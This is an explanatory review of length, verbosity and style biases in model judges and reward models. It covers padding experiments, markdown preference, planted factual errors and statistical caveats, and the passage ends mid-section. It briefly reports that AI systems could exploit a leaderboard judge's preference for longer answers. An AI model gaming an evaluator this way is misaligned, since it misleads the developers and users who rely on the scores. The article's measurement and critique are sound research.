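# Length, verbosity and style biases in model-based evaluation

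## How model judges score answers and what counts as a bias

A model judge is a language model prompted or trained to score an answer or choose the better of two. Developers use model judges to compare chatbots, rank them on leaderboards and produce preference data for training new models. Many judges favour longer answers, or answers with more headings, bullet points and confident phrasing, even when these additions don't make the answer better. Researchers use the term "length bias" for a preference for length beyond what the content warrants. Style bias is a preference for formatting, tone or expressed confidence beyond what the content warrants. Either bias can distort a ranking, and length bias can give developers a reason to make their models write longer answers.

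### Why models do the judging

A program can mark a multiple-choice question against an answer key, but it can't mark a travel blog post that way because thousands of different posts would be acceptable. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) argued for using models as judges because open-ended questions have no reference answer, older measures that count the words shared with a reference text work badly on them, and human raters are slow. In their tests, GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another.

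Model judges also spread because they cost less than human annotators. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, put the cost of a human comparison at about 75 cents and a GPT-4 comparison at about 5 cents. The gap has since grown. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge for roughly a tenth of a cent per verdict. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, paid annotators $5 per comparison (12 minutes at $25 an hour), though those annotators also wrote out their reasons on five criteria.

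### The forms of judging

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees one prompt and two answers, and picks one or declares a tie. Some judges favour the answer shown first, so careful researchers run each comparison twice, with the order reversed, and record a tie if the two verdicts conflict. Comparing every pair of models takes many more judgments as models are added, since ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950.

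In single-answer scoring, the judge grades one answer on its own instead of comparing two. Zheng and colleagues expected this method to miss small differences between answers and its grades to shift when the judge model changes. With either method, the judge can also receive a reference solution. On a small set of maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference solution and in 3 of 20 with one.

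*Open Rubric System* (2026) describes rubric grading as splitting overall quality into separate, fine-grained criteria. Soumik used five criteria (accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and reasoning depth), each scored from 1 to 5, with a separate final verdict. A rubric does not by itself remove the effect of length, since longer answers have a natural advantage on completeness and depth. It can also introduce another bias. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found that judges prefer score options at particular positions in the rubric's list.

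A reward model learns from preference data to give any answer a numerical score, which developers use as the target when they train another model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tests reward models by having them pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing earns 25%. Most reward models use the same arithmetic as chatbot rankings.

### From verdicts to scores

The simplest summary of many comparisons is the win rate, the share in which a model's answer beats a baseline's. Some judges report a probability instead of a choice, and the win rate is then the average probability. If a judge gives a model's answers a 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 chance of being better on three prompts, the win rate is 60%. A model compared with itself should score 50%.

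A win rate needs a common opponent. Where many models meet in many pairings, analysts usually fit a Bradley-Terry model, a logistic regression that gives each model one strength score. If model A has strength *a* and model B has strength *b*, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

Suppose A beats B in 75 of 100 comparisons. The odds are 3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so A's strength is 1.10 above B's. If B beats a third model, C, in 60 of 100, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and B is 0.41 above C. With C fixed at 0, B scores 0.41 and A scores 1.50. The formula then predicts that A would beat C about 82% of the time, even though the two have never been compared. If they are later compared and A wins only 70%, the regression adjusts the scores to best fit all three results.

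A Bradley-Terry reward model applies the formula to single answers. Training on pairs in which a rater preferred one answer adjusts the model's scores until the preferred answers tend to score higher. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that only the differences between scores are meaningful: scores of 1.2 and 0.1 imply the same 75% preference as scores of 11.2 and 10.1, and neither score is a probability that an answer is correct. Combining every quality of an answer into one number also allows surface features to influence the score. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), if many of the preferred answers in the training data are highly detailed, the model may learn to reward detail on all prompts, including those where it is irrelevant.

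### MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena

MT-Bench is one of three evaluations that recur throughout the research on length and style. Zheng and colleagues released it in 2023 with 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and roleplay. Researchers still test judges on it, but it separates strong judges poorly. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) covers 21 judges and reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 differ by 0.6 points of agreement on MT-Bench and by 9.3 points on JudgeBench, a set of hard questions with verifiable answers.

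AlpacaEval has 805 instructions and a fixed baseline model, which was GPT-4 Turbo when Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues described the benchmark in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). The tested model and the baseline both answer every instruction, and a GPT-4 Turbo judge gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

Chatbot Arena uses human votes to compare models. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side and votes before learning the models' names. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. They explained that the site had replaced Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, with Bradley-Terry scores, which are better suited to statistical estimation. The platform was later renamed LMArena and then, in January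 2026, Arena. By then it claimed more than 5 million monthly users.

### Longer answers, padded answers and biased judges

A judge that often picks the longer answer may be choosing correctly. For example, a judge might compare three answers to the question "At what temperature does water boil?"

| Answer | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Short | At sea level, 100 degrees Celsius. | 6 |
| Fuller | At sea level, 100 degrees Celsius; in the mountains it is lower, by about one degree for every 300 metres. | 20 |
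| Padded | At sea level, 100 degrees Celsius. In other words, water at sea level boils when it reaches 100 degrees Celsius. | 20 |

A hypothetical judge rewards useful facts and slightly penalizes needless words, so it prefers a fuller answer to a short one and a short answer to a padded one. If it compares a short answer with a fuller one 70 times and a short answer with a padded one 30 times, the longer answer wins 70 of the 100 comparisons. Length is then correlated with winning, even though the judge gives no credit for length.

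A second judge only counts words. It picks the longer answer all 100 times, and on the 70 comparisons with the fuller answer its verdicts match the sensible judge's exactly. No number of such comparisons could distinguish the two judges. That requires a comparison in which the difference in length does not match the difference in content, such as the short answer against the padded one, or the fuller answer against the padded one, where the word count is equal and only the facts differ.

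Saito and colleagues had one small model write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts and asked GPT-4 to compare them. When the answers differed greatly in length, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer one. The researchers declined to call this a bias, because the longer answers might have been better.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) treated the quality a judge perceives as the sum of two things: "desirability", which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and "information mass", the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. Their judge was a GPT-4 version from late 2023. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones, but an answer pasted three times lost to the original, so this judge did not reward length alone. Pasting is a crude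 form of padding, and a judge that penalizes it may still reward an answer that repeats the same point in different words.

Soumik built pairs for both sides of the distinction. In 50 expansion pairs, one answer is about 2.8 times as long as the other but adds no facts, so the right verdict is a tie. In 25 truncation pairs, the shorter answer is a cut-off copy of the longer one, so the longer one should win. All five judges in the study passed the truncation test, choosing the complete answer in 88 to 100% of cases. A judge that always picked the longer answer would also pass, so length bias has to be measured on the expansion pairs.

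### Two definitions of bias

Every measurement of bias needs a standard to measure from, and studies use two.

One way to identify bias is to compare a judge's verdicts with verdicts known to be correct. Soumik's expansion pairs are constructed so that the correct verdict is known. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so a judge that picks the longer answer 30 times out of 50, the shorter one 10 times and a tie 10 times scores +0.40. Claude Sonnet 4's score was negative, meaning it chose the shorter answer more often than the longer one. It is debatable whether a mild preference for the more concise of two equally informative answers counts as a bias, since many editors share it.

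An answer key allows a firmer definition of length bias. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines it as a judge's accuracy when the correct answer is the longer one, minus its accuracy when the correct answer is the shorter one. Reward models can differ widely on such a measure. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a reward model built on DeBERTa, a small older language model, chose the correct solution to school maths problems 84% of the time when that solution was verbose and 50% when it was concise. A newer one built on Llama leaned the other way, at 56% when the correct solution was verbose and 81% when it was concise.

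The other standard for bias is human preference. Saito and colleagues compared how often a judge agrees with human raters when the humans chose the longer answer and when they chose the shorter one. An unbiased judge agrees equally often in both cases. Mikhailov and colleagues compared the choices of twelve judges with those of human annotators on the same pairs of answers. On average, the judges picked the longer answer 64.9% of the time and the humans 60.2%. This standard treats the human rate as normal and counts only the 4.7-point difference as bias.

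Some studies report only the cases where the judge and the human disagree. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice in 419 cases, and in 248 of them (59%) it chose the longer answer and the human chose the shorter one. This figure is harder to interpret because it depends on how often the humans chose shorter answers.

A judge can be biased towards length by the standard of correct verdicts but not by the standard of human preference, because people favour longer answers too. In the multilingual comparisons of *PARIKSHA* (2024), human raters leaned towards longer answers slightly more than the model judges did. The judges therefore showed no excess length preference relative to humans, though both might have been biased relative to correct verdicts.

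The right standard depends on what the verdicts are for. Saito and colleagues argued that a judge that replaces human raters in training only needs to reproduce their choices, whether or not the longer answers are more helpful. But a judge that matches human preferences on ordinary answers can stop matching them when developers begin to tailor answers to the judge. AlpacaEval's makers at first did not control for length because human raters had shown similar biases. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, Dubois and colleagues report, AI systems could exploit the judge's bias toward longer answers in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

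A correct verdict is a better standard than human preference where one exists, but most open-ended questions have none. That is why model judges came into use, and why human preference has to be the standard for these questions, although it is noisy. In PRIMEAPE, for instance, a single annotator labelled each comparison and a reviewer then checked it, so it is unknown how often two annotators would have agreed.

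### The direct effect

The same problem can be described causally. The model that wrote an answer affects both its content and its length, and each of these affects the verdict. A model can therefore beat its rival by writing better answers, or by writing longer ones if the judge scores longer answers higher. Dubois and colleagues call the advantage that comes through length an indirect effect. The direct effect is the part of the advantage that remains when length, or style, is held fixed.

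Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons with a baseline, but only 52% of those in which both answers have the same length. If the two sets of prompts are otherwise alike, 2 points of the model's 10-point lead over an even 50% are a direct effect of the model, and the other 8 are associated with length. Few pairs of answers have exactly the same length, so AlpacaEval uses regression to estimate the equal-length result. Arena's style control makes a similar adjustment to human votes. Both methods rely on assumptions about how else long and short answers differ.

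Holding length fixed also has a drawback. The two routes overlap because adding facts takes words. In the boiling-point example, the fuller answer needs its extra 14 words to say anything about mountains. A model that wins by adding such facts can lose some credit for them when an adjustment attributes the gain to length.

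## Experiments that lengthen an answer without improving it

To find out whether a judge rewards length itself, researchers change an answer's length and try to leave everything else alone. The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Take an answer to a prompt.
2. Make a longer version with the same content.
3. Ask the judge to compare the two versions, once with the longer one first and once with the shorter one first.
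4. Record how often each version wins.

If the longer version of an answer has the same content as the shorter one, the judge should declare a tie, or pick the shorter version if the extra words make the answer tedious to read. Researchers call a deliberate change to an answer, such as this added length, a perturbation.

Showing both orders matters because a judge can strongly prefer the first answer. When Zheng and colleagues gave three judges pairs of very similar answers, Claude-v1 favoured the first one in 75% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 50% and GPT-4 in 30%. If the longer version always came first, Claude-v1 would appear to favour length even if it didn't.

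There are several ways to add the length. The table applies four of them to a short answer about the boiling point of water.

| Method | Longer version of "At sea level, 100 degrees Celsius." | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | At sea level, 100 degrees Celsius. | Easy to spot, and rare in real answers |
| Paraphrase | At sea level, 100 degrees Celsius. Put differently, sea-level water has to reach 100 degrees Celsius to boil. | The new wording may be clearer or less clear |
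| Filler | Many people wonder about this, and the answer is simple. At sea level, 100 degrees Celsius. | Changes the tone as well as the length |
| Model-written expansion | At sea level, where air pressure is about one atmosphere, water boils at 100 degrees Celsius and turns to steam. | Can add facts or errors |

Repeating text keeps the content fixed, but chatbots rarely pad their answers that way. An expansion written by a model is much closer to the wordiness of real chatbots, but it may also add new information, as the example does about air pressure. AlpacaEval prompted the tested models to be more verbose, which produces new answers instead of padded copies.

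### The repetitive-list test

Zheng and colleagues ran an early padding experiment in 2023. They picked 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, asked GPT-4 to rephrase each list without adding information, and inserted the rephrased list before the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten. A judge failed the test if it rated the longer answer higher.

Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). In one example, about the central dogma of molecular biology, the padded answer defined transcription and translation twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 both described the padded answer as more detailed, while GPT-4 pointed out the redundancy and chose the original.

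The researchers also showed the judges pairs of identical answers, which the judges always scored as ties, so the failures weren't caused by a general inability to declare a tie. The failures occurred even though the researchers' default prompt for pairwise comparisons told judges not to let length influence the verdict.

The test is too small to measure GPT-4's failure rate precisely. With 2 failures in 23, a 95% interval runs from about 2% to 27%. GPT-4 also wrote the rephrased lists, so its good result might not hold for padding from another source. All three judges date from 2023, so their failure rates are now mainly of historical interest.

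### Repeated sentences in four languages

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) pads an answer by repeating sentences at the end, so KC counts the original as the better answer and any verdict for the padded version as an error. The method works the same way in any language because it only copies sentences.

KC took ten answers in each of four languages from Aya, a multilingual dataset, and padded each answer at two settings. Judging every comparison in both orders gave 40 verdicts per language. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, run in a compressed 4-bit version on an Apple computer.

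| Language | Verdicts for the padded answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English | 3 of 40 | 7.5% |
| Arabic | 7 of 40 | 17.5% |
| Swahili | 7 of 40 | 17.5% |
| Hindi | 10 of 40 | 25.0% |

The Qwen judge chose the answer padded with repetition in at most a quarter of its verdicts, whereas a judge picking at random would choose it half the time.

KC's data are too limited to support its conclusion that the judge was significantly easier to fool in Hindi than in English. The difference is seven verdicts. Even if all 80 verdicts were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 7% of the time, and they aren't independent, because each answer supplied four of them. Across all of KC's perturbations, which included shuffled sentences and altered numbers, the judge also gave the same verdict in both orders for only 63% of English pairs and 48% of Swahili pairs. Some of its verdicts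 for padded answers may therefore be random errors rather than signs of a preference for length.

BabelJudge combines its measurements into one reliability score that hides most length bias. Its verbosity penalty applies only when a judge picks the padded answer more than half the time, so none of the four languages lost points for it.

### Fifty expansions and twenty-five truncations

Soumik tested model-written expansions on five judges between April and June 2025. The 50 questions were split evenly among maths, coding, creative writing, factual questions and instruction following. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the base answers, which averaged 64 words, and the expansions, which averaged 178 words and were supposed to add no new facts.

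The bias score runs from −1 to +1, and a positive score means the judge chose the longer answer more often than the shorter one. For the 25 truncation pairs, Soumik shortened complete answers from an average of 485 words to about 182, cutting only at the end of a sentence, and recorded how often the judge chose the complete answer.

| Judge | Bias score on expansions | Chose the complete answer over the truncated one |
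|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

The truncation results are most informative for the two judges at the bottom, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Their near-perfect accuracy on truncations rules out the possibility that they gave padding no credit because they ignored length and detail altogether or simply preferred short answers.

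A list of main claims in Soumik's paper contradicts these figures. It includes a preference for concise answers and a negative score "across all models", although three of the five scores are positive. The claim may be left over from an earlier analysis, since Soumik explains elsewhere that the original calculation confused an answer's position with its length and that the published scores correct this.

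### How much fifty pairs can establish

With only 50 pairs, the scores have wide margins of error. If *L* is the share of verdicts for the longer answer, *S* is the share for the shorter one, *b* = *L* − *S* is the bias score and *n* is the number of pairs, then an approximate 95% interval is

*b* ± 1.96 × √((*L* + *S* − *b*²) / *n*).

In the earlier example, with 30 verdicts for the longer answer, 10 for the shorter one and 10 ties, *L* is 0.6, *S* is 0.2 and *b* is +0.40. The expression under the root is (0.8 − 0.16) / 50 = 0.0128, and its square root is 0.113, so the margin is about 0.22. The interval runs from +0.18 to +0.62, so the bias is clearly above zero, but its size is very uncertain.

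Ties reduce the margin. A score of −0.12 means the shorter answer won six more times than the longer one, but many combinations of wins, losses and ties give that difference, and Soumik's table of scores doesn't list the ties.

| Ties | Longer answer wins | Shorter answer wins | 95% interval for a score of −0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 28 | −0.40 to +0.16 |
| 12 | 16 | 22 | −0.36 to +0.12 |
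| 30 | 7 | 13 | −0.29 to +0.05 |
| 44 | 0 | 6 | −0.21 to −0.03 |

By this approximation, Claude Sonnet 4's score is statistically distinguishable from zero only if at least 40 of its 50 verdicts were ties. On MT-Bench, Claude declared a tie in 24% of comparisons, equivalent to 12 in 50. It may have declared more ties on the expansion pairs, since their answers were more alike, but it would have needed more than three times as many. Its score also turned slightly positive, to +0.06, when Soumik's prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. These results therefore don't establish that Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter answers.

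The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are significantly above zero regardless of the number of ties. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of +0.24 is significantly above zero only if it had at least ten ties. The gap of 0.56 between Llama and Claude is too large to be explained by sampling error, so the judges differed, even though the sign of Claude's score is uncertain.

Another problem is that in 16 of the 50 pairs, the version that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote as an expansion was shorter than the base answer. Soumik kept these pairs and scored each verdict by which answer was longer. A judge that always chose the rewritten version, whatever its length, would therefore pick the longer answer 34 times and the shorter one 16 times, for a score of +0.36. Most of a positive score could come from a preference for Gemini's rewrites. The scores would be easier to interpret if they covered only the 34 pairs in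 which the expansion was longer.

Some figures called verbosity bias also can't be compared with scores from padding experiments. *Reliability without Validity* reports a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 of its judges on MT-Bench, with GPT-4o-mini the highest at 0.010. That measure uses a fixed calculation based on length differences, with a single rubric, and the researchers caution that they haven't shown the bias to be gone under other rubrics or tasks. GPT-4o-mini wouldn't necessarily score 0.010 on Soumik's expansions.

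### Padding the better answer or the worse one

A judge can change its verdict because of padding or because it is inconsistent. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, separated the two by sending every original prompt twice. They subtracted the share of verdicts that changed when the same prompt was sent again from the share that changed after padding. If a judge changes 12 of 100 verdicts after padding and 2 of 100 on a plain repeat, the difference is 10 percentage points. They call the difference a bias only if the lower end of its 95% interval is above 5 points.

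Their pairs also differ from Soumik's. Each question, from maths and science datasets, has two answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote to be equally correct and complete, but one is clearer and more coherent. The researchers padded the worse answer in one test of 500 pairs and the better answer in another 500. Both tests are necessary because they expose different biases. A judge that rewards padding might switch to the worse answer when that answer is padded. A judge that penalizes padding would pass that test, because the padding would make it more likely to reject the worse answer, so only padding the better answer can expose its bias.

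The researchers ran both tests on seven language models, two of them older (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) and five from 2026. They also tested eight typed decision models, which give a probability for each answer instead of writing out a verdict. The typed decision models were more biased overall than the 2026 language models, but only two of the twelve tests in that comparison involve padding.

When padding is added to the better answer, a changed verdict isn't always a mistake. The two answers were equally correct, and the better one was better only because it was clearer. Padding makes an answer less clear, so it may remove that advantage, and a judge that then switches to the other answer could be right. The 5-point threshold and the repeated prompts can show that the padding changed verdicts, but not that the changes were errors.

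*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested multimodal models, which can process images as well as text, as judges on pairs of answers with the same meaning, an original and a wordier version. Some of the judges strongly favoured the wordier version, and as a group they were affected more by verbosity than by the order of the answers.

### Verbose solutions and reward models

Reward models score one answer at a time, so the order of the answers doesn't matter. *One Bias After Another* tested five of them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known answers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution to be two to three times longer, adding explanation and context but keeping the final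 answer. The rewrites averaged 477 words.

A reward model passes if it gives the correct solution a higher score than the incorrect one. The incorrect solution stays the same, so any difference in the model's accuracy between concise and verbose versions of the correct solution has to come from the rewriting.

The researchers also tried to remove the bias from inside the reward models. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, the vector *h*, and its last step converts *h* into a score. The researchers averaged *h* over verbose correct solutions, subtracted the average over concise correct solutions and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, *p*, that points from concise to verbose. They then replaced each *h* with

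*h* − (*p* · *h*) *p*.

The product *p* · *h* measures how far an answer lies along the direction. After the subtraction, this value is zero for every answer, so the last step can no longer use that information. The method requires no retraining.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Verbose, before | Concise, after | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
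| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model, the oldest of the five, does well at picking correct solutions when they are verbose, but only because it is picking the longer solution. When the correct solutions are concise, its accuracy is no better than guessing, and removing the length direction lowers its accuracy on verbose ones to the same level.

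The four newer models are 7.5 to 25 points more accurate when the correct solution is concise. After the removal, three of them recover most of the accuracy they had lost on verbose solutions, with almost no change on concise ones. The fourth, Skywork-Llama-8B, makes only a small gain on verbose solutions, which isn't statistically significant. The researchers attribute the reversed bias to overcorrection, since developers trained these models on data selected to discourage a preference for verbosity.

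Another possibility is that the rewrites were worse solutions. The researchers checked the original solutions for correctness and told the model to keep the same answer when rewriting, but a small model that triples the length of a derivation can easily introduce a confusing or false step. Removing the length direction doesn't settle the question, because that direction comes from comparing rewrites with originals and so captures anything the rewrites tend to have in common, including redundant steps and muddled explanations. The recovered accuracy shows that the reward models were reacting to something typical of the rewrites, but that may not have been length.

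Even so, a reward model that scores a wrong solution above a correct but wordy one has made an error, which makes the GSM8K test stronger than a comparison between two correct answers. The test doesn't show why the model gave the wordy solution a lower score, but the ranking is wrong whenever the rewritten solution still reaches the right answer.

The researchers then checked whether the correction worked beyond maths. On RewardBench 2, the rank correlation between DeBERTa's rewards and answer length was 0.61 before the correction and 0.07 after it. The newer models' rewards also rose with length before the correction, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, even though the same models had penalized verbose maths solutions. Both findings can hold because the longer answer in ordinary data is often the more complete one. A correlation on unaltered answers therefore can't replace a padding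 experiment.

The removal lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. In another test, each reward model chose the best of 64 solutions to new GSM8K problems. The share of correct choices rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, a small gain compared with the large changes on the artificial pairs.

### Checking whether the longer answer is really no better

Every padding experiment except plain repetition assumes that the added text contains nothing useful. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates verbosity with a pair of answers that shows how hard that is to ensure. The short answer says that exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one mentions jogging and cycling, recommends at least 30 minutes a day and refers to cortisol, all in one convoluted sentence. The long answer is more informative but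 harder to read, so a sensible judge could choose either.

A model that rewrites an answer to make it longer may also fix its grammar or change its tone. To control for this, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a model lengthen each answer and then rewrite the result to undo the lengthening. The judge compared the two rewritten versions and never saw the original, so general effects of rewriting should be present in both. This method doesn't control for facts that only the longer version contains.

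For each of 100 pairs of answers that differed in length, based on questions from Chatbot Arena, three people also chose the better answer, and the majority decided. The four reward models and three prompted judges in the study (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of cases. People might prefer the longer answers just as often, so that figure alone doesn't show a bias.

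Matching rates wouldn't rule out a bias either. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs and a judge also does so in 60, but only 30 of these are the same pairs. The rates match, but the judge disagrees with people on 60 pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore also counted disagreements pair by pair. For the prompted judges, length and vagueness were the two features that produced the most disagreement. This is better evidence of a problem than the 60.1%, although it doesn't show whether the judges were wrong because of the length or because they valued the added details differently.

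Human preferences are also limited because people may themselves reward length. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tested this. In its original pairs, the higher-quality output was also the longer one 99.3% of the time, and people chose it 66.9% of the time, so the researchers could not tell whether people were responding to quality or length. They then generated new versions of the weaker outputs that were longer than the best ones, and collected 300 new judgments from 12 of the original annotators. They warn that the new outputs may contain more useful analysis, and that generating and selecting text to reach a word count may change its quality in other ways, a weakness shared by the experiments on models.

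A better check would ask annotators to mark any fact, error or omission that appears in only one version, and then separately to say which version they prefer. Researchers could use the marks to find and drop pairs whose content differs. The preferences would show whether readers find the extra words a nuisance. If they do, it is reasonable for a judge to favour the shorter version. Soumik's human check couldn't do this for length, because it covered only pairs that differed in formatting.

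Such a check also needs enough pairs. If people prefer the longer version in 60 of 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%. A judge that picks the longer version 65% of the time could then favour length more than people do, less, or by the same amount.

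## Experiments that change formatting, tone or expressed confidence

Researchers test for style bias by changing one aspect of how an answer looks or sounds while keeping its facts. They might turn paragraphs into bullet points, make a neutral tone sarcastic, or put "I'm not sure, but" in front of a claim. As with padding, it is hard to make one such change without altering something else.

### Markdown against plain prose

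Markdown formats text with ordinary symbols, such as a hash sign for a heading or asterisks for bold type. For each of the 50 questions behind the expansion pairs, Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the same content in both markdown and plain prose. Each judge compared the two versions in both orders. A positive bias score here means the judge preferred markdown.

| Judge | All topics | Maths | Coding | Factual questions | Instruction following | Creative writing |
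|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.85 | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +1.00 | +0.50 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.70 | +0.55 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.15 | +0.40 | +0.35 | −0.45 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown in all 20 of their maths comparisons. GPT-4o looks almost neutral overall because it prefers markdown on factual questions and prose in creative writing, and the two preferences nearly cancel out. Each topic has only ten questions, so small differences between topics mean little.

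The judges' preference for markdown may reflect a real advantage, since a numbered derivation is easier to follow than the same steps run together in a paragraph. To check, Soumik and one volunteer picked the version they would rather read and use in 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 63% and 50% of the time, or 57% overall. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%.

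This check is very small. One of the two annotators designed the study, and the two agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what coin flips would produce. Soumik excluded a third annotator who had picked the first response every time. The stated margin of error is 13 points either way, which puts the human rate between 44% and 70%. Even that range assumes that two verdicts on the same pair are independent.

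Llama's 73% is just outside that range, but ties make its preference look weaker than it was. The human annotators never declared a tie, while Llama declared one on about a quarter of the pairs. When Llama picked a winner, it chose markdown 22 times out of 23. Excluding ties, GPT-4o chose markdown 57% of the time, the same as the human rate. Four of the five judges therefore seem to favour markdown more than the two annotators did, but two annotators are too few to show by how much.

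Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict lowered the score from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude and from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Soumik combined the reasoning with a rubric, most of the improvement disappeared for Gemini (+0.74), and Claude's score was slightly worse than at the start (+0.73).

### Planted errors, bad grammar and short answers

Soumik's two versions have the same content, so a judge that prefers markdown is not choosing a less accurate answer. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested whether judges would accept factual errors if an answer was better presented. They had GPT-4 write six types of answer to each of 40 general-knowledge questions, with one version of about 100 words and another of about 50 for each type. Some types contained factual errors, while others were factually correct but imitated an English learner's spelling or grammar.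 Wu and Aji reviewed every answer by hand and edited those that lacked the intended flaw.

Comparing every pair of types on every question, in both orders, gave 5,280 comparisons. The judges were GPT-4, Claude-1, 377 crowd workers and 20 experts who each had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. The experts judged a sample of 200 comparisons. Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, which start at 1000. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%.

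| Answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct but ungrammatical | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |

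Both model judges rated answers with several minor errors above correct answers half as long. They also rated answers with several major errors, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to combat stress, above correct answers in poor English. The experts, by contrast, rated the correct answers in poor English 216 points above those with major errors. The crowd workers hardly distinguished between the types of answer.

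The results for short answers are harder to interpret. A 50-word answer leaves things out, and the prompt told the judges to consider the level of detail, so they had a legitimate reason to mark it down. Both models rated the short correct answers above the long ones with major errors, so length did not outweigh every kind of mistake.

A judge can favour a false answer because it missed the error or because it gave the error too little weight. Wu and Aji read GPT-4's explanations and found some cases of underweighting, where GPT-4 detected errors in an answer that contained several major errors but still preferred it to a short correct answer.

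As a remedy, they asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language, and computed an Elo rating for each. On accuracy, GPT-4 now rated the short correct answers (1158) well above the long ones with several minor errors (993), and the ungrammatical answers (1018) above those with major errors (794). The change did not fully separate accuracy from language. The ungrammatical answers contained no factual errors, yet GPT-4 still rated them lower on accuracy than answers with one minor error (1120).

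Asking about accuracy separately did not help the crowd workers, who rated short answers with several major errors at 955 and short correct answers at 963. Separate questions don't help raters who don't check the facts. GPT-4 and Claude-1 date from 2023, so their ratings are now only of historical interest, but the method would work with any judge.

### How judges weigh style against correctness

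In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) also named the criteria, but kept an overall verdict. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions on which a judge compares each model's answers with those of an early version of GPT-4. They rewrote the judge's instructions to ask for an overall preference and a preference on each of completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, but did not specify how to weigh the five criteria.

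Across the tested models, the overall score correlated most strongly with the style score (0.999), followed by completeness (0.963), correctness (0.881), safety (0.727) and conciseness (0.114). These correlations are averages over four judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

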